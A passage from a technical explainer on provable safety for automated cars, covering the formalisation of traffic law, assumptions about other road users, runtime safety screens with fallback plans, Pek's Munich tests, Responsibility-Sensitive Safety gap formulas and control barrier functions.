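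Other problems come from the law. German law requires a "sufficient distance" from the car ahead. Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues worked with legal experts to make this exact, drawing on court decisions and a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), another survey, mentions two seconds as a typical legal threshold. At 72 km/h, the rule of thumb gives 36 metres and the two-second rule gives 40. The stopping-distance condition for two cars gives 15 metres, plus an allowance for reaction time. A verifier could check a controller against any of these distances, but it can't determine which one a court would accept.

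Rules also have exceptions. A car must not cross a solid white line, but it may do so with caution to get past a stalled vehicle. Some researchers add layers of exceptions to a basic rule. Others rank the rules so that a car breaks the less important one when two conflict, for example by leaving its lane to keep clear of a pedestrian. Mehdipour and colleagues give a case that a ranking does not settle. A car detects a parked vehicle and what may be a pedestrian, but it detects pedestrians less reliably than vehicles. Keeping clear of the pedestrian ranks higher, but it isn't obvious how much that should count when there may be no pedestrian.

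Mehdipour and colleagues suspect that a fairly small set of basic formulas could be combined to express any traffic law. Finding that set is an open problem, and so is showing that a collection of rules is complete and free of contradictions. All the verification papers they reviewed use the simplest kind of specification, that some undesired event never happens. They call verifying more complicated rules for every possible behaviour of the car and its surroundings "still an unsolved problem". A very fast verifier would help a lot, but only after somebody had written the rules.

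Language models might speed up the writing of formal traffic rules. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to turn 20 traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Direct translation got 60% of them right. Prompting the model to first identify who may do what, and then describe the traffic scene, raised this to 75%.

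GPT-4.1 is far behind today's models, so the score probably understates what is now possible. But all 20 rules come from German court decisions about a single road marking, the solid white line. So even with better models, much of the law on that line will still be in judges' rulings rather than the traffic code, and future cases will add to it.

### What other drivers may do

The proof for two cars in one lane assumes that the lead car cannot brake harder than 8 m/s². If the lead car might hit a fallen tree and stop instantly, the rear car would need a gap of 40 metres instead of 15. That gap is practical on an empty motorway, but in heavy traffic other drivers would keep moving into it.

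Assuming the worst about every surrounding car is unworkable. If every driver in dense traffic wanted to hit the car, it would probably collide every few seconds, according to *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022). *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) considers a milder case, in which a car must allow for other vehicles braking as hard as any vehicle in the world can. The paper predicts that this would be safe but not very useful, because it would slow traffic and annoy other drivers.

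Engineers therefore assume only what is "reasonably foreseeable". *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023), for example, sets limits in its model on how fast other road users will move along and across the road, and on how weakly they will brake. But some people exceed any limit that leaves the car room to drive. If this happens in one encounter in a million, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each have a thousand encounters a day will meet such a person about ten times a day. Most of these cases would probably end harmlessly, but the proof covers none of them.

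Another option is to assume that everyone else obeys the law. A car that is proved safe on this assumption should never be to blame for a crash, which matters to its manufacturer, but the proof does not cover a pedestrian who crosses on a red light. Luis Gressenbuch and Matthias Althoff trained a network to predict when other drivers are about to break a rule, so that the car can prepare. These predictions are useful in practice, but a proof that relied on them would depend on another unproved network.

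Hidden road users cause a similar problem. In their survey, Mehdipour and colleagues describe a lead car that changes lanes and reveals a stationary vehicle too late for the car behind to stop. An advance proof can exclude this case by assuming that the lead car stays in its lane, but on real roads the automated car has to allow for obstacles in every space it can't see into. They consider it infeasible to check enough situations in advance, and favour having the car check its plans while driving against everything nearby road users could legally do next. If the car can't find a safe plan in time, it carries out an emergency manoeuvre that it has already checked.

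### New software, roads and objects

A fast verifier would help most with software updates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that it would take 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes no more than one fatality per billion hours. If someone then changed a single line of the planning code, the driving would have to start again, whereas a proof could be rerun in a second.

The evidence that the model is accurate may not apply after the update, though. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts a car's accident rate almost perfectly. Engineers then install a new driving policy that, very rarely, does something so odd that it confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include that reaction, because the old policy never provoked it. The new policy could therefore be dangerous even if it passed every test in the simulator, or was proved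 safe using the same model of human drivers.

A result can also fail to hold on a new road. Ghalan and colleagues applied their method to a simulated highway and to a city road with tighter bends, training separate networks for each. The network trained in clear weather on the highway could also drive there in fog, as the verifier had predicted. Its counterpart on the city road left the lane. The researchers also trained 16 networks for the city road on all the weather conditions. None passed in 83 laps, judged by a stricter standard than the researchers used elsewhere. They ruled out network size, image resolution and bad luck in training, which left the road as the likely cause. The cars drove at a constant 20 mph with no other traffic, so the road's shape alone was probably enough to change the outcome.

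The hardest changes to handle are objects that nobody anticipated when building the model. If electric scooters appear on the streets after engineers have trained an image generator, it is unlikely to draw them, and a limit on pedestrians' speed will be wrong for their riders. Engineers can compare recordings from real roads with the model and widen the model when it doesn't cover something in the recordings. Mehdipour and colleagues call this conformance checking and think it gets too little attention. However, it can only bring the model up to date after a new object has appeared.

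### Manheim and Dietterich

In 2024 David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk and policy, argued online that provably safe cars are feasible if the claim is narrow enough. His argument has four premises:

- Engineers can prove that a car's basic software is free of certain faults, as others have done for operating-system kernels.
- They can measure how often sensors fail and use backups to reduce the risk, as they do with other hardware.
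- Safe driving means not causing accidents, and formal rules for this already exist. Manheim relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced in 2017.
- A simple program, itself proved correct, can stop the neural network from breaking those rules.

He concludes that engineers could build a car with a provable limit on its risk of causing a crash.

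Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, replied that nobody can prove safety in an open world, meaning one where new things keep appearing. He reasons as follows:

- A car can be suitably cautious only if its perception system measures its own uncertainty accurately.
- Researchers know how to do this for situations that resemble the training data. For anything new, the system first has to detect that it is new.
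- Detection works only if the network's internal representation separates unfamiliar things from familiar ones, and Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee this.
- Predicting movement raises the same difficulty, since a car may meet toddlers, deer, kangaroos and vehicles that nobody has invented yet.

Manheim accepted Dietterich's conclusion as a general claim but denied that it affects his own narrow claim. He also adopted Dietterich's suggestion to call the goal provable safety "modulo assumptions", meaning that the proof holds only if the listed assumptions do. Researchers could then measure progress by how far they shrink the list.

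So both accept proofs with stated assumptions, and neither expects a proof without them. Their real disagreement is about perception. Manheim treats a perception error much like a hardware fault, with a rate that engineers can measure. This works for a radar unit, because a manufacturer can run a thousand of them until they fail. But no such test can show how often a network will misread objects that nobody has photographed yet. The second premise therefore holds for sensors but not for the network that interprets their data, and on this point Dietterich has the better argument.

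His argument is consistent with a low risk, and a company can still estimate that risk by counting how often its cars misread a scene over millions of miles. The estimate remains useful as long as the roads stay much the same. But it is based on measurement, and the final guarantee can be no stronger than that evidence.

Manheim's premise about RSS was originally that cars following its rules would only *have* accidents if their sensors were wrong. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that a slippery road could also cause one, and that the proof concerns a very simplified world. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, lightning and meteors. The corrected claim is easier to defend, but it is a weaker guarantee for the people in and around the car.

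Another participant doubted that a simple program could control the network's output. They thought the program would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim agreed that this is the hardest part of his plan but saw no reason to think it unsolvable.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Manheim offered the car as a near-term example of "guaranteed safe AI", the programme that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. The programme doesn't require certainty, since the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. It also requires a model of the world, but only one that covers whatever is relevant to the specification.

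How hard this is depends on the specification. For two cars in one lane, the relevant facts are positions, speeds and brakes, but for "never hit a pedestrian" they include everything that might hide a person or make her run.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, a system could hardly get accurate enough data about its starting conditions to prove anything strong. The objection about rules seems weak for driving, because simple mechanics describes a braking car well enough if the model leaves a margin for error. The objection about data is much stronger, because a car must work out from camera images who is standing at the kerb.

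In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says he thinks some proposals for proving biological safety would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes formally verified software but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety. Driving requires far less scientific progress than biology does, so his point about microbiology is a weak objection to provably safe cars.

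### Unsolved or impossible

Some of what people want from a proof is impossible, even with faster computers and better mathematics. No one can guarantee that a car will never be in a collision, and a finite set of recordings can't prove that a model includes everything a car will ever meet.

Much of the rest is unsolved, but nobody has shown that it's impossible to write a traffic code in logic, make image generators much more faithful, or build verifiers that can handle complicated rules. The limits on other drivers' behaviour are a different kind of problem. Engineers can write down any limits they like, but regulators and the public have to decide which risks those limits may leave out.

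Researchers in 2026 mostly describe the gap as unfinished work. Akinwande and colleagues call the verification of controllers that use cameras "largely open", and Ghalan and colleagues find that hardly anyone has tried to verify end-to-end driving networks against realistic disturbances. Guan and colleagues, who surveyed end-to-end driving, write that formal verification of these networks is much less developed than benchmark testing, and that most papers report better scores rather than guarantees. They expect that a practical system will need a check on the network's actions. They warn that a check that is too strict can leave the car stuck, and one that is too lenient adds little protection.

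## How does a screen check an action before the car carries it out?

A screen predicts where the proposed action would take the car and checks whether the car would still have a safe way out from there. If so, the car carries out the action; otherwise, it does something else, usually braking.

The screen only has to check an action in the car's current situation. An engineer who verified the controller in advance would have to cover every traffic situation, and do so again after every update, as Krasowski (2024) points out in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*. Pek, Koschi and Althoff estimate in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that there are at least 10⁸² distinct traffic situations, even if each speed, position or lane width can take only 20 values.

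### One pass through the loop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stalled lorry 56 metres ahead, and traffic fills the lanes on either side. The car can brake at 5 m/s². The network makes one proposal per second, which is much slower than a real one but keeps the arithmetic simple. Each time, the screen goes through six steps:

1. Estimate the state. The sensors put the lorry 56 metres away and the car's speed at 20 m/s. A real screen would use a range for each number to allow for sensor errors.
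2. Receive the proposal. The network proposes to hold 20 m/s for the next second.
3. Predict the result. The car would end up 36 metres from the lorry, still travelling at 20 m/s.
4. Test the predicted motion. The car would not touch anything during that second, so the proposal passes this test.
5. Look for a fallback from the predicted state. A fallback is a plan that takes the car to a safe state, for example by braking to a stop. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 40 metres and only 36 would be left, so no fallback exists.
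6. Pass, change or replace the proposal. Here the screen rejects it, and the car brakes now, while it still has 56 metres.

The screen has to finish before the car needs its next command. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) note in their survey of such methods, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, that traffic can't be paused while the screen computes. The computing time also varies, because a busy junction has more road users to predict than an empty road. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, start with a rough, cautious check and refine it if time remains. A screen can also keep the last fallback in memory, so the car has something safe to do when a check is late.

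### Not yet a crash, but too late to stop

A screen that skipped step 5 would have let the car hold its speed. One second later, the car would not yet have hit anything, but it would no longer have been able to avoid the lorry. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state.

Looking further ahead helps, but any fixed horizon can still be too short. If the screen checked three seconds of travel at 20 m/s, it would detect the lorry from 60 metres away, in time to stop. At 35 m/s (126 km/h), the car covers 105 metres in three seconds but needs about 122 to stop. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, gives a similar example of a collision-free plan that ends at high speed just before some road works.

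The solution is to require the plan to end with the car standing still in a place where it is allowed to stay. The screen then doesn't need to predict anything after the stop, so a check of a few seconds covers an unlimited time.

Pek calls a state "invariably safe" if the car can stay free of collisions from there indefinitely. One such state is standing still behind a stopped vehicle. Any state with a collision-free path to a known safe state is also safe, so others can be found by working backwards. Computing all of them would take too long in a moving car, so Pek's screen uses only those in which the car has enough distance to brake or enough room to swerve into the next lane. Leaving out some safe states makes the screen stricter than necessary but no less safe.

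### The proof by induction

The central claim is that the car always has a safe fallback if it starts with one and the screen passes only actions that leave the car with one.

Let Fₖ be the car's fallback at decision k, meaning a plan it can start at once and follow to a safe state without a collision. The car is initially parked, and F₀ is to stay parked.

Now suppose that the car has a fallback Fₖ at decision k, and the network proposes an action u. There are two cases:

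- The screen establishes in time that u causes no collision before the next decision, and finds a fallback that works from every state u could lead to. The car carries out u and has the new fallback, Fₖ₊₁, at the next decision.
- The screen fails to establish this. The car carries out the first part of Fₖ instead. At the next decision, the rest of Fₖ is still a safe plan, so it becomes Fₖ₊₁.

In both cases the car reaches decision k + 1 without a collision and with a fallback. By induction, this holds at every later decision. Pek's proof for a full driving system has the same structure.

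As with the narrow claim, the proof doesn't depend on how good the network is. It also holds if the screen misses a fallback, though the car will then brake unnecessarily, which is annoying.

### What the proof assumes

The proof uses all of these assumptions:

- The car has a safe fallback when the system starts.
- The true positions and speeds lie within the error margins of the estimate, and the estimate includes everything the car could hit.
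- Other road users stay within the limits that the screen assumes, for as long as the fallback lasts.
- The car responds to commands closely enough that it ends up in one of the predicted states.
- The state at the end of the fallback remains safe for as long as the car stays there.
- When a check fails or is late, the car follows the stored fallback.
- Commands reach the brakes and steering only through the screen, and the screen's software and hardware work as designed.

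Engineers can build a car that starts from a standstill, stores its fallback and lets no action bypass the screen, but they have much less control over fog, ice and other drivers.

The assumption about the end of the fallback is also questionable, because another driver can run into a stopped car. Pek justifies it on legal grounds. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep enough distance to avoid hitting the vehicle in front, so a rear-end collision would be the other driver's fault.

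### Simplex, shields and predictive filters

The proof holds for any safe replacement for a rejected action. Three common designs differ mainly in which replacement they choose, as the example of the car approaching the lorry shows.

Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, has two complete controllers. One performs well but is hard to verify, and the other is simple and trusted. When the car is about to leave the region from which the simple controller can keep it safe, a switch puts the simple controller in charge. Here it would brake at 5 m/s². After one second the car would be travelling at 15 m/s with 38.5 metres left and would need only 22.5 metres to stop, so the switch could return control to the network. If the network again proposed to hold the car's speed, it could do so for one second before the simple controller had to take over.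 The passengers would feel the car brake, hold its speed and brake again, but engineers only have to verify the simple controller and the switch.

A shield restricts the actions the car can take. Könighofer and colleagues describe how a program can construct one from a safety requirement and a model of the surroundings, by treating driving as a game against everything else on the road. The shield allows an action if the car can still meet the safety requirement afterwards, whatever the other side does. Some shields replace an unsafe choice, while others remove the unsafe options before the network chooses. For example, if the network could pick any whole-number acceleration from −5 to 2 m/s², the second kind might leave it only −5 to −1.

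Pek tested a shield of this kind on a learned controller that chose between keeping its lane, moving left and moving right on a simulated three-lane motorway. The controller completed ten runs of about eight minutes each without causing a collision, but without the shield it crashed in nine of the ten runs, after 30 to 412 seconds. The comparison probably exaggerates the shield's benefit, because training with a shield does little to teach a controller to avoid collisions by itself.

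Shields are easiest to build when the network chooses from a short list of actions and the model has a manageable number of states. A shield computed in advance has to store whether each action is allowed in every reachable state, and Könighofer and colleagues report that this becomes intractable in large environments. They also describe a shield that computes this during operation, but it has no guaranteed time limit, so it suits systems that can safely stop and wait for an answer, which a car on a motorway cannot do. Where the model is uncertain, a shield can instead block actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, but this gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

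A predictive safety filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the car safe. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger of ETH Zurich developed this approach for learned controllers. At each decision, the filter solves an optimisation problem:

choose a plan u₀, u₁, …, u_N that makes |u₀ − u| as small as possible, stays free of collisions and ends in a safe state.

Here u is the network's proposal. The car carries out only u₀ and keeps the rest of the plan as a fallback. For the car approaching the lorry, u is 0 and the filter would choose a deceleration of about 0.9 m/s².

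Making the smallest correction at each step doesn't necessarily give the smoothest drive. Here it only postpones the discomfort. After one second the car would have 36.5 metres left and would need all of them to stop, so it would have to brake at the full 5 m/s² from then on. The filter also has to solve an optimisation problem at every decision, and if it doesn't find a solution in time, the car falls back on the previous plan.

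### Turning an offline proof into a check

The machine-checked proof for two cars in one lane covers a braking rule, but the car's actual commands may come from a network. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer show how to apply a proof about a model to a network's actions. Their approach relies on the freedom that a verified model usually leaves the controller. In one of their examples, a car may either accelerate at a fixed rate A or coast, and the proof covers every sequence of these choices. The proof therefore covers a network's action if that action is one of the permitted choices and the car then moves as the model predicts.

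The theorem prover KeYmaera X can turn such a model into arithmetic formulas for the car to evaluate while driving, and can prove that the formulas are correct. Fulton and Platzer use two kinds of formula.

A controller monitor checks the proposed action. For the example, it requires the new acceleration to be either A or 0.

A model monitor compares what happened with what the model allows. If the car started at speed v and accelerated at A for t seconds, it should now be travelling at v + At and have covered vt + At²/2 metres.

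A model monitor could detect the worn tyres that the two-car proof did not account for. After one second of braking from 20 m/s, the car would be travelling at 16 m/s instead of the expected 15. But by then it would have braked too weakly for a full second.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the surroundings behave as modeled, a learner restricted to approved actions never violates the safety property, even during training. When the model monitor detects a mismatch between the surroundings and the model, their algorithm lets the learner try any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on a public road a prepared emergency stop would usually be better.

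The method was tested on a simulated cruise controller that learned by trial and error. The table shows the results from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps.

| Training | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitors prevented every crash, as the theorem guarantees. But the controller still lost track of the car ahead from 96% of the starting states, so most of what it learned was safe but not very useful. Fulton and Platzer then broke the model's assumptions by randomly shifting the cars closer together, with a 5% chance each time. The controller trained with monitors crashed from five starting states, and the ordinary one from 10,561.

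### Legal safety

The fullest application of the screening loop to driving comes from the Technical University of Munich (TUM). In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules, however unlikely their actions are.

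The screen works out the region that each road user could occupy at each moment. It looks three to six seconds ahead, according to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*. Pek's thesis lists the limits it assumes, most of which come from the Vienna Convention. They include:

- Vehicles do not reverse in their lane, leave the road or move into a lane for oncoming traffic.
- They stop accelerating at the speed limit, multiplied by a factor that allows for some speeding.
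- They keep a safe distance behind the automated car, and also when they merge in front of it.
- Pedestrians stay below a maximum speed and cross the road roughly at right angles.

To save time, the screen uses simple equations of motion that let road users move more freely than they really can. The predicted regions are therefore too large, but they include every real movement within the limits. If the engineers forget a traffic rule, the regions also become larger and the car drives more cautiously. When the screen detects a road user breaking a rule, it stops applying that rule to its predictions for that road user.

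The predicted regions grow quickly with time and can eventually block the whole road, so few long plans would pass in full. The screen therefore approves only the first part of the planned trajectory, up to the last moment from which the car can still reach safety. From there it adds a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all the predicted regions and ends with the car stopped in a safe place or following another vehicle at a safe distance.

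While the car drives the approved part of its plan, the screen checks the next part. If that part passes, as it usually does, the car doesn't use the fail-safe trajectory. Otherwise, the car follows that trajectory until a new plan passes. The trajectory remains valid even if other drivers do something unexpected, because it allows for all their legal moves.

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), Althoff and Dolan had already compared predicted regions in this way on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon. Pek's method adds a continuous supply of fallbacks, whereas some earlier methods could reject a plan and leave the car without a safe alternative.

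### Three scenes from Munich

The researchers recorded real traffic in and around Munich with a BMW test car, then ran the screen on the recordings. They chose three kinds of situations where many urban accidents happen.

In the first scene, the car planned to turn left across the path of oncoming vehicles and a cyclist. For three seconds, the screen could not rule out a collision, so the car slowed down and prepared to stop before the junction. Once the cyclist had passed, the screen approved the turn ahead of the oncoming traffic. It accepted only fallbacks that ended before or after the junction, so the car would never stop in the middle of it.

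The second scene is a lane change in dense traffic. A vehicle approaching from behind in the other lane could legally speed up and close the gap. The screen still let the car begin to move over, because the car could swerve back into its own lane. The gap stayed open, and the car completed the change without using a fallback. A screen that required certainty about the whole manoeuvre before it began would have kept the car in its lane.

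In the third, a man looking at his phone walks off the pavement in front of the car. The screen's rules forbid pedestrians to cross in front of a passing car, so it would not normally have predicted this. The researchers removed that rule for him before he stepped out, and the fallback slowed the car in time. This depended on somebody expecting an illegal move. Pek suggests that a separate prediction program could decide when to remove the rule.

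### A planner that ignored other traffic

The induction proof implies that even a terrible planner should be safe if a screen checks its actions. To test this, the researchers ran the junction and pedestrian scenes with three planners, one of which ignored all other road users.

With that planner, the car still waited at the junction and turned without a collision. It approached the junction more aggressively than with the other planners, so the screen had to brake harder, at up to 6 m/s². In the pedestrian scene, the car kept switching between the planner's trajectory and the fallback. It avoided the pedestrian and averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly faster than the 6.09 m/s with a planner that took other traffic into account.

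The result supports the proof, but it comes from only two recorded scenes. The other road users also followed their recorded paths, so the test could not show whether a driver behind the car would react badly to its sudden braking.

Pek also tested whether a real car can follow the fallbacks, in 127 runs on a closed BMW track in August 2018. In some runs, a planner produced random trajectories, with foam dummies in the car's path and simulated vehicles as moving traffic. The car stopped or swerved in time, even in heavy rain, with sideways accelerations of up to 4.8 m/s².

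### How often the screen stepped in

Pek recorded four trips by a human driver on a 17-kilometre route in and near Munich to find out how often a screen would interfere with ordinary driving. The screen later checked the driver's inputs, assuming the driver would hold each one for six seconds. On average, the screen took 20 milliseconds to predict the other traffic and 16 to compute a fallback, well within the roughly 200 milliseconds between sensor updates.

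On the trip with the most rejections, the screen rejected 101 of 6,157 inputs, or 1.6%. The trip lasted 21 minutes, so the screen rejected an input about every 12 seconds on average, although some rejections came in clusters. Pek reviewed all 101 by hand and judged 47 to be justified and 54 needless.

| Reason for rejection | Number | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
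| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian entering the lane | 3 | justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the screen | 33 | needless |
| Optimisation program failed to find a fallback | 14 | needless |
| Another vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | needless |

More complete traffic rules would remove many of the needless rejections. For example, the screen predicted that oncoming vehicles would turn across the car's path because its rules did not include their duty to give way.

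Pek reports zero cases in which the screen passed an unsafe input. That result follows from the thesis's definition of safety rather than from an experiment, because the thesis classes an input as safe whenever it meets the legal specification, which is exactly what the screen checks.

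## By what rule does the screen call an action safe?

Pek's screen calls an action safe if it meets a legal specification, but other screens use other rules. Engineers can write the rule by hand, such as a minimum gap, a limit on how fast a safety margin may shrink, or a comparison of the planned path with every place that other road users could reach. They can also train a neural network to separate safe states from unsafe ones. When one car is following another, one of these rules can accept an action that another rejects.

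### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the company Mobileye, starts from the duty of care. This is the legal idea that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The researchers break it down into five rules for a driver:

- Do not run into the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take right of way that others have not given.
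- Take care where the view is limited.
- Avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing another.

The rule about the car in front becomes a minimum gap. To find it, suppose that the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, until it stops. The rear car needs t seconds to respond and may be accelerating at a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars:

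- During the response time, the rear car covers v_r·t + a·t²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + a·t.
- While braking, it covers at most (v_r + a·t)²/(2b_min).
- The lead car covers v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops.

The rear car avoids a collision if the gap is at least

v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max).

For example, let both cars travel at 20 m/s, with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking. The lead car covers 25 metres, so the minimum gap is 40.4 metres.

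A screen can apply this rule directly. While the gap is large enough, the network may do anything except accelerate harder than a. Once the gap is too small, the car has t seconds before it must brake at b_min or harder, and it must keep braking until the gap is large enough again or the car has stopped. Safety is proved by induction, as it is for fallbacks.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, explains that a rule of this form is useful because it reduces a question about the future to a condition on current positions and speeds, which a computer can check immediately.

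In traffic, the car works out a limit on its acceleration for each other vehicle separately and obeys the strictest one. This works because the researchers chose duties that don't conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front. The screen would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes much more computing.

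Oncoming cars in the same lane share responsibility for avoiding a collision, so the minimum gap has to cover both stopping distances. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before. If the car on the correct side brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 6 m/s², the minimum gap is about 112 metres. Strauss and Mitsch proved this distance rule too.

The rule for following another car is based only on braking. *ScenePilot* (2026) points out that a car that can't avoid a crash by braking alone may still avoid it if it also steers. RSS distances are therefore often larger than physically necessary.

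### Who sets the numbers

The minimum gap depends heavily on the numbers in the formula. The table shows how the gap changes when the example's other values change, with both cars still travelling at 20 m/s.

| Change | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 22.0 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 m |
| Lead car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Lead car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |
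| Both cars on a 10% downhill slope | 55.2 m |
| Ice limits the rear car's braking to 1 m/s² | 206 m |

Raising b_min from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly halves the gap, which makes the car much more useful in traffic. But if the car follows at 22 metres and its brakes then deliver only 4 m/s², the gap is 18 metres too short in the worst case. A higher b_min also makes the screen brake harder whenever it intervenes.

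The value of b_max is a guess because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note, the rear car can't determine how well the lead car's brakes work. They argue that regulators should choose the numbers, because the numbers define what a driver may assume about other people. The values could differ between human and automated drivers, and between dry roads and snow.

Regulators have settled few of these numbers, and an overview from the standards body IEEE (2022) found only two precedents. German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Under the UN rule for automated lane keeping, any braking above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, so a car that relies on b_min = 6 m/s² is relying on an emergency manoeuvre by that definition.

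*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives another set of values, which it attributes to UN Regulation 157: a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, and maximum braking of 6 m/s² for the automated car and 7 m/s² for the other car. With these values and *a* kept at 2 m/s², the RSS formula gives a gap of 25.5 metres.

IEEE 2846 is a standard for such assumptions. It lists what engineers must assume a limit for, such as a lead car's braking or a cyclist's sideways speed, but it gives the limits as symbols without values. The working group has since published guidance on how to find and check the values. The standard does not cover errors in perception, and the group says that following it does not guarantee a safe system.

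### Slopes, ice and unequal brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the RSS formula under real road conditions. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, supported the work, and Mobileye's test cars were already using RSS.

On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes. A 10% slope reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s², which affects the car with weaker brakes more. Curves also reduce braking, because the tyres must also supply the force that turns the car. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and turning uses 6 m/s², only about 5.3 m/s² is left for braking.

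The lead car can brake harder than expected if its owner has fitted better tyres or brakes. The rear car can brake less hard than expected because of worn pads, overheating or a splash of water. Grip can also differ between the two cars on the same stretch of road. In snow, the lead car may brake on a track that other tyres have cleared, while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice.

Koopman and colleagues calculated minimum gaps for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more, where g is 9.8 m/s², and the lead car at no more than 1 g, the gap is 40.5 metres. If ice cuts the rear car's braking to 0.05 g, the gap is 695 metres. The gap ranges from 1.4 to 727 metres across all the combinations they considered. A car that always kept the largest gap would be safe in this respect but impractical.

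They also found a case that the original formula does not cover. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but a car can hit another before either has stopped. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the lead car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². Ignoring the response time, the rear car needs 56.25 metres to stop and the lead car needs 50, so the formula gives a gap of 6.25 metres. But the rear car would gain 12.5 metres on the lead car in the 2.5 seconds before their speeds match, so it hits the lead car.

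The original proof assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the lead car's maximum, which rules this case out. The assumption is reasonable when b_max is a worst-case value, but it fails if an engineer enters a low estimate of a particular lorry's braking. The corrected formula also calculates how close the cars come while both are moving, and uses whichever gap is larger.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operational design domain, which is the range of roads, weather and speeds for which a driving system is approved, into small regions. One region might be flat, dry motorway and another a hill with patches of ice. Each region has its own limits and its own proof, and the car switches between regions as conditions change. It can also switch early, for example by slowing down before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing.

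This keeps the proofs exact and confines the uncertainty to the choice of region. That choice is still hard, because testing a car's brakes now and then doesn't measure the grip of the road 50 metres ahead. *VLM-CASE* (2026) also argues that no single set of values suits all conditions, and uses a vision-language model to adapt the limits. If the model fails to detect the ice, the limits will be wrong, so the guarantee again depends on a neural network that nobody has verified.

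### Control barrier functions

RSS doesn't restrict the network until the gap is too small, and then it requires firm braking. A control barrier function allows the screen to intervene earlier and more gently. Engineers first used these functions for adaptive cruise control, according to *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026).

The function, usually written h, gives each state a number. States where h is zero or more count as safe. The screen limits how fast h may fall, and the limit gets stricter as h approaches zero. For car following, a simple choice is

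h = gap − 1.5v,

where v is the rear car's speed. This is zero or more when the rear car is at least 1.5 seconds behind. The screen then requires

dh/dt + 0.5h ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes. In other words, h may fall at a rate of at most half its current value per second. It can get closer and closer to zero but never goes below it.

Suppose the gap is 40 metres, the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and the lead car at 18 m/s. Then h = 40 − 30 = 10. The gap is shrinking by 2 metres per second, and accelerating at a reduces h by a further 1.5a per second. The condition becomes

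−2 − 1.5a + 5 ≥ 0,

so a can be at most 2.0 m/s². If the network proposes 3 m/s², the screen reduces it to 2, and if it proposes 1, the screen leaves it alone. With a gap of 30 metres, h would be zero and the car would have to brake at 1.3 m/s² or harder.

Engineers also have to choose the factor, which is 0.5 here. With a factor of 0.1, the car would already have to brake at about 0.7 m/s² at 40 metres away. When the screen can change the steering as well as the speed, it searches for the permitted command closest to the proposal, as a predictive safety filter does.

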